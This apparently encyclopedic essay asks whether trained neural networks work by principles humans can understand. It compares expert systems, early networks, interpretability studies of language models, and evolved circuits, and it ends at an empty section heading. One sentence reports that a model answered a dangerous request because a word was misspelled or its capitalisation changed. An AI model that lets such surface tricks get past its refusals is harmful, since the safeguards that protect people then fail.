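# Can trained neural networks come to work by principles humans can understand? Learned and designed systems compared

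## What it means for a network to work by an understandable principle

Most present-day AI, from chatbots to image recognition, uses artificial neural networks. People choose a network's size and training data, but nobody writes the procedure it uses to do its task. A training program finds that procedure through repeated correction and leaves it spread over thousands or billions of numbers. It is unsettled whether a person could understand how the finished network works, as one can understand how a tax calculator works. Trained networks are usually compared with designed systems, whose procedures people write in advance.

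### Weights, neurons and gradient descent

A network consists of simple units called neurons, mostly arranged in layers. A neuron receives numbers over several connections, multiplies each by that connection's weight (a stored number), adds up the products and passes on the result, often after a small adjustment such as turning negative results into zero. This output is its activation. For a given wiring, the weights alone determine what the network does with an input.

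Gradient descent is the standard way of setting them. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and should learn to double its input. It starts at w = 3. For the input 2 it gives 3 × 2 = 6, where the right answer is 4. Take the error to be the square of the difference, (6 − 4)² = 4. At w = 3.001 the output would be 6.002 and the error about 4.008, so the error grows about eight times as fast as the weight. That rate, 8, is the gradient. A larger weight makes things worse, so training moves the weight down, by a small fraction of the gradient (0.05, say):

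new w = 3 − 0.05 × 8 = 2.6

The output is now 5.2 and the error 1.44. The next step takes w to 2.36, and after ten steps it is about 2.006. Training a large network applies the same arithmetic to every weight at once. A method called backpropagation computes all the gradients in one pass, from the error back towards the inputs.

A programmer with the same task would write "multiply the input by two." The trained network learns nearly the same rule, and anyone can read it off the weight. But the programmer has to know the rule, while the person training the network needs only examples of right answers and a way to measure error.

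That difference starts to matter when a network has more weights. In *microgpt* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reduced the training of a language model to 200 lines of code. His program trains a tiny model of the same general kind as ChatGPT on about 32,000 first names. The model's 4,192 weights start out random. At each of 1,000 steps, the program runs the model through a name, measures how badly it predicted each next letter, and adjusts every weight slightly. After about a minute on a laptop, the model produces new names such as "kamon" and "karia". Names rarely have three consonants in a row, and "q" tends to come with "u". The trained weights reflect regularities like these, though no line of the program mentions them. Karpathy says the model learns no explicit rules, only a probability distribution that happens to reflect them. His description covers the model's output but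 not how the 4,192 weights produce it, so the weights could still contain something quite rule-like.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, base their argument on the difference between understanding the code that defines a network and understanding the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can follow those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and although all of them can be inspected, nobody the two researchers knew felt they understood how it tells a cat from a dog. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI systems with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed that feature. Amodei says AI systems are grown more than they are built,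 a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah.

### What there is to understand

"Understanding a network" can mean understanding the method that trained it, the facts it has learned, what its individual parts do, or the procedure the whole network carries out. People who disagree about whether networks are understandable often have different meanings in mind.

Researchers disagree about whether we understand even the training method. Lillicrap and Kording hold that we "undeniably understand" the training code. Zachary Lipton took nearly the opposite view in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He argued that for simple linear models one can prove that training reaches a unique solution, whereas for deep networks the methods plainly work, but nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Both views can be right, because one can understand every step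 of the training code without knowing why it produces a network that works.

Another difficulty is that some facts can't be derived from a principle and have to be stored. Lillicrap and Kording's example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. A network's size is therefore weak evidence against a simple procedure inside it, just as a long telephone directory can have a short rule for using it. But Lillicrap and Kording's worry extends beyond stored facts. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although the game can be played in 255,168 ways. Nobody knows such a short list for Go, and they expect that any small set of rules would leave out others that still matter a good deal. If they are right, most of a Go network is something between a fact and a method, and it may not be possible to separate the two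 cleanly.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe anything that processes information, and his terms are the standard way to separate a procedure from its goal and its physical form. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the levels with sorting. The top level, which Marr confusingly called computational, is the goal of putting a list of names in order. The algorithmic level is the procedure used to sort them, and several procedures reach the same goal. The implementation level is what physically carries out the procedure, and the same procedure can be carried out by a program on a laptop or a person shuffling index cards.

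For trained networks, the top and bottom levels are fairly well understood, and the gap is in the middle. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that people define the training goal explicitly and can reason from it to behaviour. Language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even where frequency ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fit this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, a number that appears less often in writing. The prediction required no examination of the network's internals, but it leaves the middle level, the procedure GPT-4 uses to count, completely unknown. At the bottom level, *A Mathematical Philosophy of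 Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) observes that there is essentially nothing left to find out, since the weights and multiplications are all on record.

### Four tests of a principle

A principle belongs to that middle level. It states how a system gets from input to output. Four tests separate a principle from a mere description. It must be short, and it must predict cases that were not used to find it. Changing the parts of the system it names must change the output in the way it implies. Finally, the same principle must recur when someone repeats the training.

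An observer might watch a clerk put name cards in alphabetical order and propose that the clerk takes each card in turn and slides it left past every card that belongs after it. Programmers call this procedure insertion sort.

The proposal is short. Ten cards can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and a table of what the clerk does with each would be exact but useless, while the one sentence covers them all and larger piles too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanation as this kind of compression, with the caveat that a zip file is also compressed and explains nothing. An explanation therefore has to be short in terms a reader can use.

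To test the proposal on new cases, an observer has to predict the steps as well as the finished pile, because every correct method ends with the same pile. If the cards are sorted by insertion, a pile of ten that is already in order should take nine comparisons, and a pile in reverse order should take 45. Those counts rule out a merge sort, which orders small piles and then combines them, because it never needs more than 25 comparisons for ten cards. They don't rule out a bubble sort, which keeps swapping neighbours that are out of order until none are left and would also take nine and 45. The observer therefore has to look at the pile halfway through as well. By then, insertion will have put the cards on the left in order among themselves, while a bubble sort will have put the cards at the far end in their final places. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish an explanation that only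 gives the same outputs as a network from one whose steps match the steps inside it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into the internal workings of networks, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that someone who understands a mechanism should be able to use it to predict behaviour even on arbitrary inputs, or else to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

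Another test is to interfere with a part that the proposal names, such as the clerk's judgement of which of two cards comes later in the alphabet. If the clerk is told to judge by the first letter only, cards that share an initial should stay in the order in which they arrived. If they come out fully sorted anyway, something other than that judgement sorted them. Researchers can interfere with networks very precisely. Amodei describes how Anthropic found a combination of neurons that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up, after which the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence about one part, but little evidence about how the model puts an answer together.

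The fourth test asks whether the finding was a fluke. Teach twenty new clerks by marking their finished piles right or wrong, without ever showing them a method. If most of them arrive at insertion, the proposal describes what this task and this teaching tend to produce. If they all differ, it was a true account of one clerk. Networks face the same test because training begins from random weights. Karpathy's code fixes the random seed at 42, which makes every run draw the same starting weights; with another seed, training sets off from somewhere else. An account that fails here is not thereby false, but it covers one network and not a kind of network. (Whether the tests can single out one account at all, or leave several standing, is in dispute.)

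A system made of neurons and weights can do well on such tests, at least if nobody trained it. In 2026 researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of a small network directly, number by number. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the work in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) and examined a network that Astra had written for Breakout, the old computer game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights differ from zero. Two AI models, each working independently, translated the network into ordinary code using its weights and a description of the game, without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tried. In both translations, two neurons detect the ball's direction, another four compute the column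 where it will come down, and the next layer sends the paddle there. Nothing in the network connects to the bricks. By contrast, a network produced by ordinary training used nearly all its weights, most of them small.

The same experiments bear on Lillicrap and Kording's 2019 remark that, with a proper middle-level language for networks, people could construct powerful ones directly, without training. Astra did this for a game that can be played well with a few rules. For recognising handwritten digits, where nobody has such rules, its networks were right 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82% accuracy, and training a network of the same shape gives 97%. Training evidently produced something that Astra could not write down. We can't tell from the score whether this is a principle nobody has yet stated or a mass of detail that can't be summarised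 briefly.

### Understandable to whom

Lipton separated two things that people want when they ask for an understandable model. One is transparency about how the model works, which he considered for the whole model, its parts and the training algorithm. The other is explanation after the fact, which gives useful information about a decision without necessarily revealing how it was made. People mostly explain themselves in the second way. Such explanations can mislead, as in Lipton's example of college admissions, where officials have credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" that in fact disguised racial discrimination. Similarly, a second model can learn from the explanations human players gave for their moves, and then produce explanations that sound right but may not describe what the first model did. An account like that can be short and even predict the first model's behavior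 fairly well, but it should fail when someone interferes with that model's workings.

Lipton's strictest standard for the transparency of a whole model is that a person could take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human limits narrow the range of plausible times to a few orders of magnitude.

Whether a principle is understandable also depends on what the reader already knows. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra a network of about 20 neurons containing six counters and asked after how many steps each output would repeat, a number that can exceed ten trillion. Astra read the period of each counter off the weights and combined them with the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical result about remainders in division.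 This explanation makes the network understandable only to readers who know the theorem, who can check every line. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that networks which generalise are understandable to humans, depends on the reader in the same way.

How much people can understand about a network also depends on their tools, which have recently improved fast. Across 1,461 problems about small networks, Astra solved all 478 in which a program had written the weights, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights. However, most of those failures also depended on how a network treats real data, such as photographs, that Astra never saw. When the weights were trained but the answer did not depend on unseen data, Astra failed only 6% of the time. On 30 of the harder problems, Astra solved 13 and its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 29. A tool that can repair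 a network has not necessarily explained it to anyone, but the amount a patient person with good software can learn from a set of weights is clearly not fixed.

Designed systems are not necessarily easier to understand than learned ones. Lipton argued that no type of model is inherently understandable, not even a rule-based one, because an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A reader may understand each rule and still not know what a few thousand of them will do together.

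## Hand-written rules and the first trained networks, from the 1970s

In the 1970s and 1980s, much of applied AI consisted of expert systems. Their makers interviewed specialists, wrote what the specialists knew as if-then rules, and added a general program that worked out which rules to apply. Like the chess programs of the time, which scored positions with hand-written formulas, these systems contained only what people had written into them. They are therefore a good test of how easy hand-written systems are to understand.

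### MYCIN and the question "why?"

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and how to treat it. It had about 500 rules. Under Rule 009, if an organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. In LISP, the programming language of the rules, the conclusion looks like this:

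(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)

CNTXT stands for the organism in question. The 800 is a strength of 0.8 on a scale where 1 means certainty, and TALLY is the confidence in the two conditions. If that confidence is 0.5, the evidence for *Neisseria* is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it tried every rule that concluded something about identity, and the conditions of those rules became further goals. Some facts, such as the result of a stain, had to come from the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, goes through a consultation in which the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed Rule 037. The organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection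 also came from outside the hospital, that would be strong evidence that the organism belonged to a family called Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY went one goal higher, to the rule that used the family to identify the organism. HOW went in the other direction, tracing the finding about oxygen to Rule 027 and the stain to an answer the doctor had given four questions earlier.

This was fairly easy to build, because every rule combined a few functions from a library of 60, and each function had a template for translating it into English. The explanation was a translation of the rule in use, so it could not differ from the mechanism, as the after-the-fact explanations that worried Lipton can. MYCIN's advice also compared well with that of experts. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated its treatment of ten meningitis cases acceptable 65% of the time, and no member of the Stanford faculty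 who took the same test did better.

William Clancey found the limits of these explanations when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that MYCIN contains no record of this reason. Only a student who knows it can see that the rule should give way when no other drug would save the child. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes such shortcuts as normal for expert systems, because programs that reasoned in smaller steps were usually too slow for large real problems.

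The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order somebody had typed them in. It looked into alcoholism before steroids because the rule about alcoholism was number 535 and the one about steroids was 543, not for a medical reason. Within a rule, the order of the conditions often did reflect a doctor's strategy, but here too the strategy was not written down. A reader could trace each step and predict the next without knowing which steps mattered and which were accidents of data entry.

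### Rules by the thousand

XCON, a larger system, turned a customer's order for a VAX computer into a complete specification of parts. The manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation, had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job before it invited John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University to try rules. By 1986, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university lecture notes, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year.

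After seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year as the products changed, or roughly 60 a week. Each rule was readable, but it applied whenever its conditions matched the current state of the order, so the effect of a new rule depended on which old rules matched the same state. XCON kept working well but became steadily harder to change, and Digital eventually developed a new rule language so it could rewrite the system.

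Cyc was an attempt to take hand-written knowledge much further. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense, the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and assertions, and people had spent more than 1,000 person-years on it. Lenat had expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. It found some commercial uses, but it never reached that point or gained the general ability that its growth was meant to bring, and people were still adding most of the important knowledge by hand. In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc still had one advantage over language models, since it could show the chain of statements behind a conclusion. Cyc therefore remained understandable as it grew, at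 least for single conclusions.

Readable names can also make a program look cleverer than it is. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976), not the McDermott of XCON, attacked his own field's use of names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". If a researcher calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, readers will assume that it understands something, and so may the researcher. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood.

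MYCIN comes through this fairly well. With G0034 in place of NEISSERIA everywhere, its calculations would be the same, and a reader could partly recover the meaning from the laboratory results that lead to G0034 and the drugs that follow from it. In Cyc, most symbols connect only to other symbols, so much more depends on the names. (The alignment researcher John Wentworth later made a broader argument about such labels.)

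### Family trees

Nobody assigns meanings to the hidden units of a trained network, those between input and output. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Geoffrey Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon, gave a network a task for which he knew which concepts would be useful, then looked for those concepts in the hidden units. The task used two invented families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The two family trees have the same shape, so everyone has a counterpart in the other family. Colin in the English family, for example, is in the same position as Alfonso in the Italian one. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) yield 104 facts, such as that Colin's father is James. Given a person and a relation, the network had to produce everyone who completed the fact. For Colin and "aunt", it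 had to produce both Margaret and Jennifer.

Hinton deliberately kept information about similarities between people out of the input. Each person had one input unit, which was on only for that person, so Colin's input was no more like his sister Charlotte's than like that of anyone in the Italian family. The 24 person units fed into only six hidden units, and the twelve relation units into another six. Both groups of six fed into a layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each person. Because six units had to represent 24 people, it helped to encode people by properties that several of them shared.

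Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and kept four for testing. He did this twice, starting from different random weights. One network got all four test facts right and the other got three. Simple association would have done badly, because the person in each test question had appeared in training only with other answers.

He then looked at the weights from the people to their six hidden units. The first unit mainly separated English from Italian, while most of the others had almost the same weights for each person and their counterpart of the other nationality. The second encoded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate activation, and the sixth encoded the branch of the family. The training data doesn't explicitly include any of these properties. None of the six units encoded sex, which surprised Hinton until he noticed that a person's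 sex is redundant in this task because the relation already determines the sex of the answer. "Aunt", for example, implies a woman, and one of the six relation units encoded only the sex of the answer. He expected that a relation like "spouse" would have made it useful to encode the first person's sex.

For example, a unit that is active for an old person combined with a relation between people of the same age, such as "husband", could push the output towards old people. Hinton called steps of this kind micro-inferences, and each one applies to many facts. But he published only the first layer's weights and didn't describe how the middle layer combined the clues, so his result covers parts of the network and not its whole procedure. He remarked that scientists would not normally accept a theory made up of a very large number of statistical "laws" that took heavy computation to apply.

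Hinton had an answer to McDermott's complaint about names. One can list the people for whom a unit is active without claiming that the unit means "old". The evidence is weaker on other points. There were only eight test answers, he did not switch off the generation unit to see whether answers came out in the wrong generation, and he described the units of one network without saying whether the other had similar ones. To make the weights easier to interpret, he also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large.

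A smaller network from the same year did give up its whole procedure. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, which made backpropagation widely known, trained a network to detect whether a row of six ones and zeros is symmetrical about its middle. It had two hidden units. The weights from the six inputs to one of them ended up as

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

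and the other had nearly the same weights with the signs reversed. Mirror positions have opposite weights, so in a symmetrical row everything cancels. For 1 0 1 1 0 1, the sum is 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, both hidden units stay off, and the output unit, which is on by default, signals symmetry. For 1 0 0 0 1 0, the sum is 14.2 + 3.6 = 17.8, and the first hidden unit comes on and suppresses the output. If the sum is negative, the second one does it. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, as in binary numbers, so each of the eight possible left halves gives a different total and only its own mirror image can cancel it.

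This is a principle in the full sense. It is short and extends to longer rows (with weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 and so on). It also implies that disconnecting the two middle inputs should make the network accept every row whose outer two pairs match. The weights show that the network learned a rule rather than memorised a list. Its score alone could not show this, because the network had seen all 64 possible rows in training.

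### Do networks follow rules?

A network that generalises might contain a rule, or might only behave as if it did. The first major dispute over this was about English verbs. Small children often say "went", then for a time "goed", and later "went" again. The usual explanation was that they memorise a few forms, discover the rule "add -ed", apply it too widely and then learn the exceptions. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), David Rumelhart and James McClelland offered a network as an alternative explanation. It had 460 input units for the sound of a verb, 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, and no hidden units. They trained it first on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then on 410 more that were mostly regular. For a while after the new verbs were introduced, it put regular endings on irregular verbs it had previously got right. Rumelhart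 and McClelland concluded that behaviour can appear to follow a rule even though no rule appears anywhere in the system.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). They traced the childlike phase to the training schedule. The network began to overuse "-ed" when the researchers suddenly added a large number of regular verbs to its training, and nothing similar happens to children. They also found that the network failed on about a third of the regular verbs outside its training set, producing "membled" for "mail", for example. It worked from sound alone, so it could not give "ring" and "wring" their different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung". It could also have learned to reverse the sounds of a word about as easily as to add an ending, although no human language forms a past tense that way.

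Much of this applied only to one weak network. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network on the same task, and it inflected nearly all new regular verbs correctly. But in 2019 Maria Corkery and colleagues gave made-up verbs to several copies of that network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies often disagreed, so how each one inflected the made-up verbs depended partly on those starting weights.

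Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument in 1988. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this property, which they called systematicity, by construction, because the same symbols go into different slots of the same structure. They argued that nothing about networks guarantees it, since one could train a network that handled the first sentence and not the second. They added that if a network did turn out to be systematic, it would be because it implemented a symbolic system, and the symbols would be the real explanation. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues report that critics commonly reply that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed, and that people are less systematic than they claimed.

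In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky proposed that rules describe networks roughly as Newton's laws describe matter. They are very good approximations under ordinary conditions, but exact laws hold only at a lower level, that of units and weights. One example was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit. Its answers obeyed Ohm's law, as though the law were written inside it, when the question was consistent and the network had enough time. With contradictory data or too little time, it satisfied as many of the constraints as it could, whereas a program that applied the law literally would have failed.

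If Smolensky is right, a principle can be true of a network and useful to know, yet still fail in unusual cases. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a network in situations nobody has tried, because they would have to know where the principle fails.

### Getting rules out from the outside

In the 1990s, engineers had the more practical aim of extracting readable rules from working networks. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's TREPAN (1996) produces a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to an answer. TREPAN runs the trained network on a set of inputs, finds the question that best separates inputs with different outputs, and repeats the process on each branch. An ordinary tree-building program soon runs out of examples, because every split leaves fewer of them on each side. TREPAN therefore generates new inputs that resemble the real ones and runs the network on those too.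 A question can have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which keeps the tree small.

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of new cases in which the tree and the network give the same answer. On four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and recognizing certain stretches of DNA, fidelity ranged from about 86% to 96%.

Some of this agreement follows from accuracy alone. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 90% of the time must agree in at least 80% of cases, even if they work in completely different ways. TREPAN uses only the network's outputs, so the tree is no evidence that the network uses the same tests. A hospital might still reasonably prefer the tree to the network.

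### Symbols in language models

Language models reopened the dispute, because they do much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks would struggle with. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 (2019) wrote had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data. They also list failures that seem unsystematic, such as a model answering a dangerous request because a word was misspelled or the capital letters were changed. They conclude that symbols belong at Marr's top level, which describes a system's goal, because human language and computer code come from symbolic systems and a model trained on them has to solve a symbolic problem. They suspect that the way it solves the problem lies somewhere between a plain implementation of symbols and something with no symbols at all.

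Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for symbols in the procedure itself. They gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, with words drawn at random:

fig car fig / sun tea sun / box jar …

The pattern is ABA, so the word after "box jar" is "box". Under the rule ABB, it would be "jar". Because the words are random, remembering which words tend to go together doesn't help. The model got 95% right.

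Yang and colleagues proposed three steps, each carried out by a different group of attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier words to the current one. In early layers, some heads compare the words within an example and mark the last one as a repeat of the first or the second. Yang and colleagues treat this mark as a variable, like A or B. Heads in the middle layers continue the sequence of variables by predicting that A comes next. Later heads look up which word A stands for in the unfinished example.

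They tested this by transplanting activations between two prompts. The second prompt uses the same words under the other rule:

car fig fig / tea sun sun / jar box …

The right answer is again "box", and each finished example ends in the same word as before, but that word's role has changed from repeating the first word to repeating the second. The test is to copy the output of an early head at those final words from the second prompt into the first. This should change nothing if the head carries the word itself, but should move the model towards "jar", the second word of the unfinished example, if the head carries the role. The model did move towards "jar" for a fairly small set of heads in early and middle layers. A similar swap that kept the rule and exchanged the words identified the late heads.

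Ablation supported the same conclusion. As the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to do as much damage. This is much stronger evidence about a procedure than Hinton's work or TREPAN provided, though it covers one easy task in one model.

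However, the variables were not clean, because the early and middle heads also carried some information about the particular words in the prompt. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model approximates their three steps, and suggest that the leftover information might explain why the subject matter of a problem affects how well language models reason about it. This is close to what Smolensky predicted in 1988. They also think the findings partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the network seems to reason by developing a kind of symbol processing, but challenge the view that such machinery has to be built in.

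Smolensky has since tested an old proposal of his own. A network that just adds up the vectors (lists of numbers) for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" can't tell who is chasing whom. In 1990 he suggested multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding. In a toy version, "cats" is the number 2, "dogs" is 5, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). With the verb left out, "cats chase dogs" becomes 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (2, 5), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (5, 2). The general formula is

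encoding = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is a word and each r its role, ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result in the same way for every input. He proposed this as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, with Smolensky among them, asked whether ordinary training leads to it anyway.

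They fitted the formula to the vectors inside a trained network, replaced those vectors with the formula's, and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right output. Ten copies of a network that reverses lists of letters still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time. The formula worked only with suitable roles. Roles based on a letter's position counted from both ends did well in all four types of network and all three tasks that they tried. Roles made of a letter's two neighbours always did worse, even though they gave the formula 729 roles instead of 21. Rumelhart and McClelland had built this neighbour scheme into their 1986 past-tense model by hand, and networks apparently don't learn it through training.

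McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven language models and could edit it. In a sentence about a clever doctor who helped a lawyer, they changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for words in roles that the researchers had left out when fitting it, which a list of word-role pairs could not do. However, they had to guess the roles in advance, and an overly detailed set of roles can fit a network that uses a simpler set. The formula also describes only the finished encoding, and they compare themselves to a biologist who studies the structure of a complete feather but not how feathers grow.

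## What pushes an optimised system towards order, from evolved circuits to simplicity bias

The networks that McCoy and colleagues examined had sorted letters and words by role, although training had rewarded only right answers. It isn't obvious why a search for right answers should ever produce a structure that people can understand, and in the 1990s a similar search produced one that its maker largely couldn't.

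### A circuit without a designer

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) let a computer program wire up a real chip by trial and error. The chip was a grid of small cells, and software chose which logical function each cell performed and which neighbours it took signals from. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, whose configuration takes 1,800 bits to specify.

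The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided none. A single cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times too fast to time the tones.

The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of strings that had scored well, with two or three bits flipped in each. At first the best circuit put out 5 volts for both tones. After about 4,100 generations Thompson could see no fault on his oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks. Earlier attempts had failed because they scored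 only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements didn't raise the score.

Thompson used ablation to find out which cells on the chip mattered. He held cells at a constant value, one after another, and left each one that way if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, and several of those had no wired path to the circuit's output. Most of these unconnected cells had a small effect, but disabling one of them badly damaged the circuit, even though its own output was not connected to anything. Thompson guessed that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

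The circuit put out 5 volts for any tone above about 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for any below about 1.6 kHz, so it generalised beyond the two tones it had evolved on. This description covers nearly all of its behaviour but doesn't explain how the circuit produces it. A wiring diagram would normally show that, but this one leaves out parts that matter. The circuit also depended on local conditions. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range it had been exposed to during evolution and began to flicker outside it. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another hundred generations of evolution there restored its performance.

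Thompson argued that engineers' circuits look so different because people can't design a circuit like his on paper. They would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it at once. Instead, engineers divide a system into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts may affect each other, and then treat each part as a single block in a larger design. On this account, designed circuits are orderly because their designers need that order, which a program that only measures output voltages can do without.

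### Tinkerers and engineers

In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes something workable out of string, wood and old cardboard, with no plan and no specially made parts. He thought that constraints and history both shape complex things, and that history matters more as complexity grows. The distinction matters to anyone looking for principles, because a constraint applies to every system of its kind and so should lead to the same structure each time, whereas accidents of history have to be learned case by case.

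John Wentworth once held the pessimistic view about both organisms and neural networks. In *Book Review*, his 2019 essay on a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon, he recalls a talk by a biologist who had evolved an electronic circuit and taken the printout to an electrical engineer. The engineer refused to analyse it because nobody had designed it for people to understand. The biologist thought all of biology was like this. Wentworth changed his mind after reading Alon's book.

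Alon's *Biological Networks: The Tinkerer as an Engineer* (2003) answered Jacob by pointing to principles of good engineering in biochemical circuits that evolved by tinkering. Some of the evidence is statistical. In the bacterium *E. coli*, certain proteins switch genes on or off, including the genes for other such proteins. Alon's map of this network has 424 nodes and 519 connections. If the connections were random, about one gene would regulate itself, but 40 do. There would also be about two feed-forward loops, where X regulates Y and both regulate Z. The real network has 42, and two of the eight possible types make up 80% of them.

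A feed-forward loop can filter out brief signals. Suppose X activates Y, and Z switches on only when X and Y are both present. A brief signal activates X but ends before Y has built up, so Z stays off. A longer signal gives Y time to build up, and Z switches on.

Alon's book also shows that a job can leave very few workable designs. A cell has to pass a signal from outside to inside, but the number of its receptors varies by chance, and 20% more receptors should mean a signal 20% too strong. The solution in real cells at first looks wasteful, since the same receptor both activates and deactivates the molecule that carries the signal inside. Let R be the number of receptors and *a* the share of signal molecules that are active. Receptors activate molecules at the rate p × R × (1 − *a*) and deactivate them at the rate q × R × *a*, where p and q depend on the signal outside. The two rates balance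 when

p × R × (1 − *a*) = q × R × *a*, so *a* = p / (p + q)

R has dropped out, and the strength of the signal no longer depends on the number of receptors.

If this is typical, noise helps push evolved systems towards order. Thompson's circuit evolved in one corner of one chip and could rely on that chip's quirks. He planned to evolve the next one on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, which should prevent it from relying on the quirks of any one chip. A circuit could still work under all those conditions and be hard to understand.

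Alon's evidence probably favours simpler mechanisms, which weakens his case. Textbooks contain the mechanisms that biologists have worked out, and maps of gene networks contain the connections they have managed to detect. But mechanisms that nobody understands yet may still be understandable. The counts of small recurring parts do show that evolved networks are far from random, though a person could know every loop in *E. coli* without knowing what the whole network does.

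### Goals that change and wires that cost

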